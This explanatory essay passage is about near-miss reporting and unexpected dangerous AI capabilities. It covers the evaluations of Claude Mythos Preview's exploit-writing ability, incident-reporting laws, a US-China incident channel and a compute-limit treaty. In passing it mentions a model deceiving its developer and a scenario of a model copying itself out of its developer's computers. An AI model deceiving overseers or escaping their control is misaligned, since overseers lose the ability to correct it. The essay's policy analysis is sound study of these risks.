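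In 1976 the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System to pass such warnings between airlines. Pilots send reports to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator normally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Pilots can usually admit a mistake without risking their licence, which helps other crews avoid repeating it.

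The nuclear industry had a similar failure. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and operators misread their instruments and shut off emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the fault in time. An engineer at the reactor's designer urged the company to warn other plants, but no clear warning had reached Three Mile Island by March 1979. A relief valve stuck open there too, the operators made the same mistake, and about half of the reactor's core melted. American power companies then founded an institute to share this kind of experience.

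The value of such a system depends heavily on how often people report near misses. Suppose a type of laboratory accident produces a hundred near misses for every disaster, in random order. If staff report one near miss in ten, the chance that a report comes before the first disaster is about 91 per cent (10/11). If fear of punishment reduces reporting to one in a hundred, the chance falls to 50 per cent.

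Near misses can also reveal an unknown danger if somebody recognises that an odd result is worth reporting. The fish scientists might notice that their virus had killed a dish of human cells used for another experiment. They could throw the dish away as contaminated, or tell other laboratories that handle similar viruses. A reporting system would have to cover unexplained results as well as spills and broken equipment, because no accident would have occurred in this case.

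## How does the problem arise in AI development?

AI developers cannot tell what a new model can do until they have trained and tested it, so they deliberately look for unexpected dangerous capabilities. The fish scientists, by contrast, would need luck to notice that their virus had killed a dish of human cells.

A large language model, the type of program that powers chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, behaves according to billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers choose the model's size, the text and tasks they train it on, and how much computing power they use. During training, software repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model predicts text better and completes more tasks. Nobody writes the rules that the finished model follows, and examining the weights doesn't reliably reveal its abilities. Developers can expect a larger model to be better overall,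 but they can only find out how much better it is at medicine or at breaking into computers by testing it.

AI companies know more about what to fear than Gerhard Schrader did. For years they have tested whether their models can help with weapons and hacking, though they can't test for dangers that nobody has imagined. So they usually know which abilities would be dangerous, but not when one will appear or how strong it will be.

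### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. The model could find unknown flaws in widely used software and write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to crash a computer or take control of it.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to exploit software flaws. They attribute the ability to general improvements in programming, reasoning and working without supervision. Anthropic did train the model to program well, though, and a programmer who can repair a flaw can often see how to exploit it. No outsider has checked the claim, because the company keeps its training data private.

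The size of the improvement was more surprising than its direction. A month earlier, Anthropic had written that its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. When the company gave Opus 4.6 a set of flaws in the Firefox web browser, it produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in a repeat of the experiment.

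They also ran the models on about 7,000 entry points in open-source software and graded the worst crash on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and went no higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched programs. It also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The OpenBSD search took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000.

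Some Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit the next morning. An ability that makes unskilled people dangerous is closer to Bostrom's "easy nukes" than one that helps only specialists, although these tests gave no evidence of harm on the scale he had in mind.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran its own tests of Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73 per cent of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on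 average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

The result of only ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate between about 7 and 65 per cent. The simulated network also had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access, but could not say how the model would perform against a well-defended one.

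Such tests can also underestimate a model, and their results can become outdated within weeks. The institute allowed up to 100 million tokens, or fragments of text, for each attempt, and the model was still improving when it reached that limit. In April, the model failed a separate simulation of an attack on industrial equipment. About a month later, a newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

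### Who learned of it, and when

Early signs during training suggested that the model would be very capable. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company therefore held, for the first time, a 24-hour internal review before letting staff use an early version widely. Like the mousepox committees, the reviewers checked for harm inside their own institution, in this case whether the model might damage the company's systems. Anthropic learned from later tests what outsiders could do with the model.

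| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 February | After the review, staff begin to use the model widely |
| Late February to early April | Staff and outside testers, some from governments, examine the model; several companies start using it to find flaws |
| Late March | Anthropic accidentally publishes a draft announcement |
| Before 7 April | Anthropic briefs senior American officials |
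| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model, its test results and a programme to repair software |
| 6 October | Anthropic opens a wider scheme for security professionals who qualify |

Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that the officials included staff of the American agencies responsible for cybersecurity and for testing AI models. Anthropic offered to help the government evaluate the model, but Platformer could not establish whether the government had accepted. The company and the government were in a legal dispute at the time because the government had tried to label Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. Nine days after the announcement, Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the White House was discussing its own use of the model. As with tabun, the authorities who heard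 about the discovery also wanted it, although in this case they could use it for defence.

Anthropic publicly announced the model about six weeks after its first wide use inside the company. No rule set that timetable. Anthropic states that even its own safety policy did not require it to withhold the model, so another company whose model had the same results could have sold its own.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the repair programme, which gave access to the model to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software. As with the DNA-screening repairs of 2025, the company could identify the people able to fix the problem and tell them first. However, the DNA researchers had one type of software to fix, while Anthropic had thousands of flaws in programs that different people maintained. When Anthropic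 announced the model, the maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1 per cent of these flaws.

Anthropic could not describe the other flaws without helping attackers, so it published hashes of some of its documents. A hash is a short code computed from a text. Nobody can recover the text from the code, but once Anthropic publishes the text, anyone can check that the two match. This proves that the company had the document when it published the hash, but not that the flaw is real, so readers still had to trust the company about most of the flaws. Outside experts hired by Anthropic reviewed a sample of 198 reports and gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89 per cent of them.

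The time available depended on how soon Anthropic's competitors caught up. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer that in about six months, models anyone can download would be as good as Mythos at finding flaws. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that OpenAI was already finishing a similar model. As with the V-series agents, one discoverer keeping quiet would have gained little time.

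Suppose the model had found 3,000 serious flaws, and human experts could check and report 20 a day. The last report would go out after 150 days. Anthropic gives software makers up to 135 days before it publishes the details, so the last repair might come after 285 days, more than three months after Stamos's deadline. To finish within 180 days, the experts would have to check about 67 a day. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* later confirmed that checking, reporting and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck. In terms of the timing condition, faster detection had lengthened the queue for action.

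Secrecy within the programme was another obstacle. At first, the partners had to keep their findings confidential, much as governments do under originator control. According to Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos*, the company later let them share findings with other security teams, regulators and the public.

### Company ratings and the limits of review

AI companies mostly decide for themselves how dangerous a model is. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) explains that their safety policies set levels of ability, such as OpenAI's "High" and "Critical", that trigger stricter safeguards. Anthropic has said that it could lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without those safeguards.

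Under this arrangement, the company that wants to sell a model also writes the scale, rates the model and decides when the precautions are good enough. It can pause training while engineers improve its controls, but a pause of a few weeks would be shorter than the months software makers may need for repairs.

Models can also produce discoveries faster than people can review them, as Anthropic found with software flaws. If a model wrote 700 mathematics manuscripts and a specialist needed ten working days to read each one, 32 specialists would need about a year to read them all. They would need less time if the proofs were written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

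Errors in pure mathematics seldom hurt anyone. If a model produced as many proposals for new chemicals or altered viruses as it does mathematical proofs, though, reviewers would have to check each one for danger as well as correctness. Lean, a proof checker, can check only correctness. A company could use other models to sort the proposals, but those models might miss the same dangers as the model that wrote them.

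### Tests, institutes and reporting duties

Testing before release is the main safeguard against unexpected abilities. Developers normally train a model to refuse dangerous requests. Because refusals would hide what the model can do, Anthropic also tests a version without this training. To assess whether a model could help with biological weapons, it uses automated tests, interviews by experts and trials in which biologists plan an attack with the model's help. Anthropic ran the longer trials on an earlier version of Mythos Preview because they take so much time. It used automated tests to check that the earlier version's abilities were similar to the final version's, but a skill that those tests did not cover could have appeared late in training.

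Tests also become less useful as models improve. Mythos Preview got nearly full marks on many of Anthropic's most objective tests, so the company had to rely more on trends and its staff's impressions. Anthropic also admitted finding mistakes late in the process that could have led it to underestimate the model.

Governments do some of this work through bodies such as the AI Security Institute, usually with the voluntary cooperation of the companies. In 2024, nine countries and the European Union, but not China, founded an international network of such institutes to develop common tests. Companies also exchange warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its members agreed in 2025 to tell each other about flaws, threats and worrying abilities in their models.

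The law requires less than this. A Californian law that took effect in January 2026 gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The European Union's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay". Both laws define an incident mainly by the harm it causes or by dangerous behaviour, such as a model deceiving its developer. On a plain reading, discovering in a test that a model can write exploits does not count as an incident under either law. However, California also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which is closer to a duty to report a discovery.

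The International Health Regulations offer a better model because they treat the fact that an event is unexpected as a reason to report it. Lawmakers could require a report whenever a new model scored more than ten times as high as the previous one on an agreed test of dangerous skills. The jump from 2 to 181 Firefox exploits would have required a report before anyone had decided what it meant. Such a rule would still miss any skill that had no test.

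### The American–Chinese channel

On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. During the preceding summer, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into outside computer systems.

ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the short official texts from both governments. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, with the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese government's version uses "AI" instead of "Super Intelligence" and puts the exchange "in November". Neither text defines an incident. Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026) points out that the White House document also doesn't specify how the channel will work or which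 agencies will run it. The official texts therefore don't establish what would oblige either country to notify the other.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that a meeting in Shenzhen, alongside the Asia-Pacific summit of 18–19 November, would advance the dialogue between the US and China, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release.

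In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country could trigger a notification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects notifications to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson also includes accidents and unexpected behaviour during research.

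The choice matters for accidental discovery because, under Chan's version, the United States would have had no reason to notify China about Mythos Preview, which had not caused an incident such as a hospital shutdown. Sisson's version might have covered it. But a rival warned that a model can break into every major operating system also learns what is possible and how far the sender has progressed. Bessent's exchange of testing methods may be easier to agree on, because one government can explain how to look for a dangerous ability without revealing whether it has found one.

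The channel also depends on what each government knows. Triolo notes that both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, then agree on when to share those reports with each other. If an American company has 15 days to tell its own government, a channel that works in minutes will not get the warning to China much sooner.

### Planning the response in advance

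A warning is useful only if the people who receive it know what to do. Mengesha argues that AI companies' safety policies focus on preventing harm and include too little about how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. Each company has rules for its own models, but none of these rules covers, for example, a model that copied itself out of its developer's computers and then failed to improve itself. In that case, everyone would be unsure how serious the danger was.

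Mengesha attributes the gap to incentives. A company that delays a product or keeps an emergency team on standby pays the whole cost, while everybody shares the benefit. Uncertainty makes this worse. In experiments where players had to contribute money to avoid a shared disaster, cooperation collapsed when they didn't know how much was needed, even though they understood the stakes.

He proposes a registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, power grid operators and government agencies would then file a plan for each one, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority could then find gaps, such as two companies that each expected the other to warn hospitals. Companies might deposit money they would lose if they failed to carry out their plans.

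The deposit would have to be large. If withdrawing a model for two weeks cost a company $20 million a day, the company would lose $280 million, so the threat of losing a $100 million deposit would not persuade it to withdraw the model. Mengesha bases the proposal on practices in nuclear safety, public health and infrastructure protection, and nobody has tried it for AI.

A panel can write scenarios only about dangers it can imagine, but practising for those can also help a company prepare for the unforeseen discoveries that matter most here, because many responses don't depend on the cause. A company that has practised withdrawing a model from all its customers within an hour can do so whether the model has started to write exploits or to do something nobody predicted.

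### A treaty based on computing power

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation, wants governments to stop the most ambitious AI development. It expects superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a treaty that the United States and China would lead.

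The treaty measures training by the number of basic arithmetic operations it takes:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |

The treaty's upper limit is strict enough to have prohibited DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. People could go on using existing models.

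Inspectors would monitor AI development by counting computer chips. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised, expensive chips, which only a few companies can make, so inspectors could track chips much as nuclear inspectors track uranium. Governments would trace existing chips through sales records, electricity use, spies, whistleblowers and inspections, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would check whether the chips at monitored sites were running old models or training new ones.

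An executive council, initially the United States and China, would run the agreement and could change the thresholds. Countries that joined would get benefits such as access to computing for permitted uses, and those that refused could face economic sanctions. The treaty would also prohibit research that brought superintelligence closer or made compliance harder to verify, including some research on training algorithms.

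A limit on computing power could help prevent accidental discoveries because nobody has to know in advance what a model will be able to do. Such a limit would almost certainly have prevented Mythos Preview, even if its drafters had not foreseen the Firefox exploits. It would also have prevented many harmless models of the same size.

### A discovery below the threshold

A limit on computing power fails if researchers find a way to get the same abilities with less of it. They do this regularly, because better algorithms and data make training more efficient. Suppose that a dangerous ability now takes 10^26 operations, a hundred times the treaty's upper limit. The time until someone could reach it below each threshold depends on how fast efficiency improves:

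| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until 10^24 operations are enough | Years until 10^22 are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 1.5-fold | 11 | 23 |
| 1.1-fold | 48 | 97 |

The research ban is therefore as important as the limit on chips. If the ban slowed progress from a threefold gain a year to a 1.1-fold gain, protection would last nearly fifty years instead of about four.

But progress need not be smooth. Suppose a team looking for a cheaper way to forecast the weather accidentally discovers an algorithm that makes AI training a hundred times as efficient. An ability that took 10^26 operations to train now takes 10^24, so developers can reach it while staying just under the limit set by the treaty's main prohibition. The team did not knowingly break the research ban, because it was not trying to advance AI.

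The treaty would still offer some protection. Anyone training a model between the two thresholds would need approval, and inspectors could test the result. The council could also lower the limits, and with only two initial members it might do so quickly. But it would have to learn of the algorithm first, so the treaty would work better if it protected people who promptly reported an accidental advance. The council would then face Szilard's problem, because a sudden change in the limits would reveal to everyone that a better algorithm existed.

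If the algorithm were ten thousand times as efficient, 10^22 operations would be enough. Sixteen H100 chips running at about half their rated speed can do roughly 8 × 10^15 operations a second, so they would finish in about two weeks, and nobody would have to declare the chips. Chips would then no longer be a bottleneck, which would weaken controls on AI much as a simpler way to enrich uranium would weaken nuclear safeguards.

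Some new abilities can appear without new training. The AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview got further on a task when it could use more tokens, and programmers can improve a model's results by giving it better tools. Because the treaty would let people keep using existing models, someone could find a dangerous use for one without crossing any threshold.

Scher and colleagues admit that new methods could make the treaty less effective. They think it would be sufficient if governments adopted it now, and they want it adopted soon, before chips spread more widely. The treaty's limits would probably delay the discovery of dangerous abilities by years, but there is no guarantee that the delay would last, because that depends on discoveries nobody has made.

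### Is a halt feasible, and would it be worth it?

Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty, and offer it as a final goal to be reached through smaller steps. The technical obstacles look more manageable than the political ones, since chips are easier to count than bacteria. But a government would also have to trust that its rival had no hidden data centre and no better algorithm, and algorithms are small enough to hide or send easily.

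Rivalry is the main political obstacle. Before the September summit, President Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Even when Anthropic warned about Mythos Preview, it concluded that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead". Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, the next competitor might need a couple of years to catch up.

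Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that racing is also dangerous for the country that is ahead. It might lose the race. It might provoke a war, because a rival that fears falling permanently behind has a reason to attack first. Or it might win and then lose control of what it has built. They do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence, and they recommend that the United States avoid provoking it.

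Their argument gives both countries a reason to prefer a joint halt over a race, but it doesn't give either a way to be sure that the other has stopped. The self-enforcing bargain, in which the leader shares its discoveries with a laggard that holds back, fits this case poorly because most discoveries that the United States could share about AI would also help China train better models.

The treaty's other drawback is that people would have to go without useful AI while they waited. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the treaty would hurt financial markets, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and create some opportunities for authoritarian control. They believe that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction justifies the treaty despite these drawbacks. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent of respondents put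 the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more if AI came to outperform people. Many specialists are therefore worried, but their opinions can't establish how large the risk is, because such an event has no precedent.

A simple calculation shows how much the estimate matters. Suppose a 20-year halt prevented medical advances that would have saved a million lives a year, or 20 million in all. In a world of 8 billion people, the halt would save more lives on average than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points. Someone who thinks the treaty would lower the risk from 10 to 5 per cent should strongly favour it. Someone who thinks the risk is only 0.1 per cent without the treaty should oppose it, unless they also count the future generations that extinction would prevent.

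A halt would also take away some protection against older dangers. Under the treaty, nobody would have trained Mythos Preview, and the 27-year-old flaw might still be in OpenBSD, though attackers wouldn't have had such a model to find it with either.
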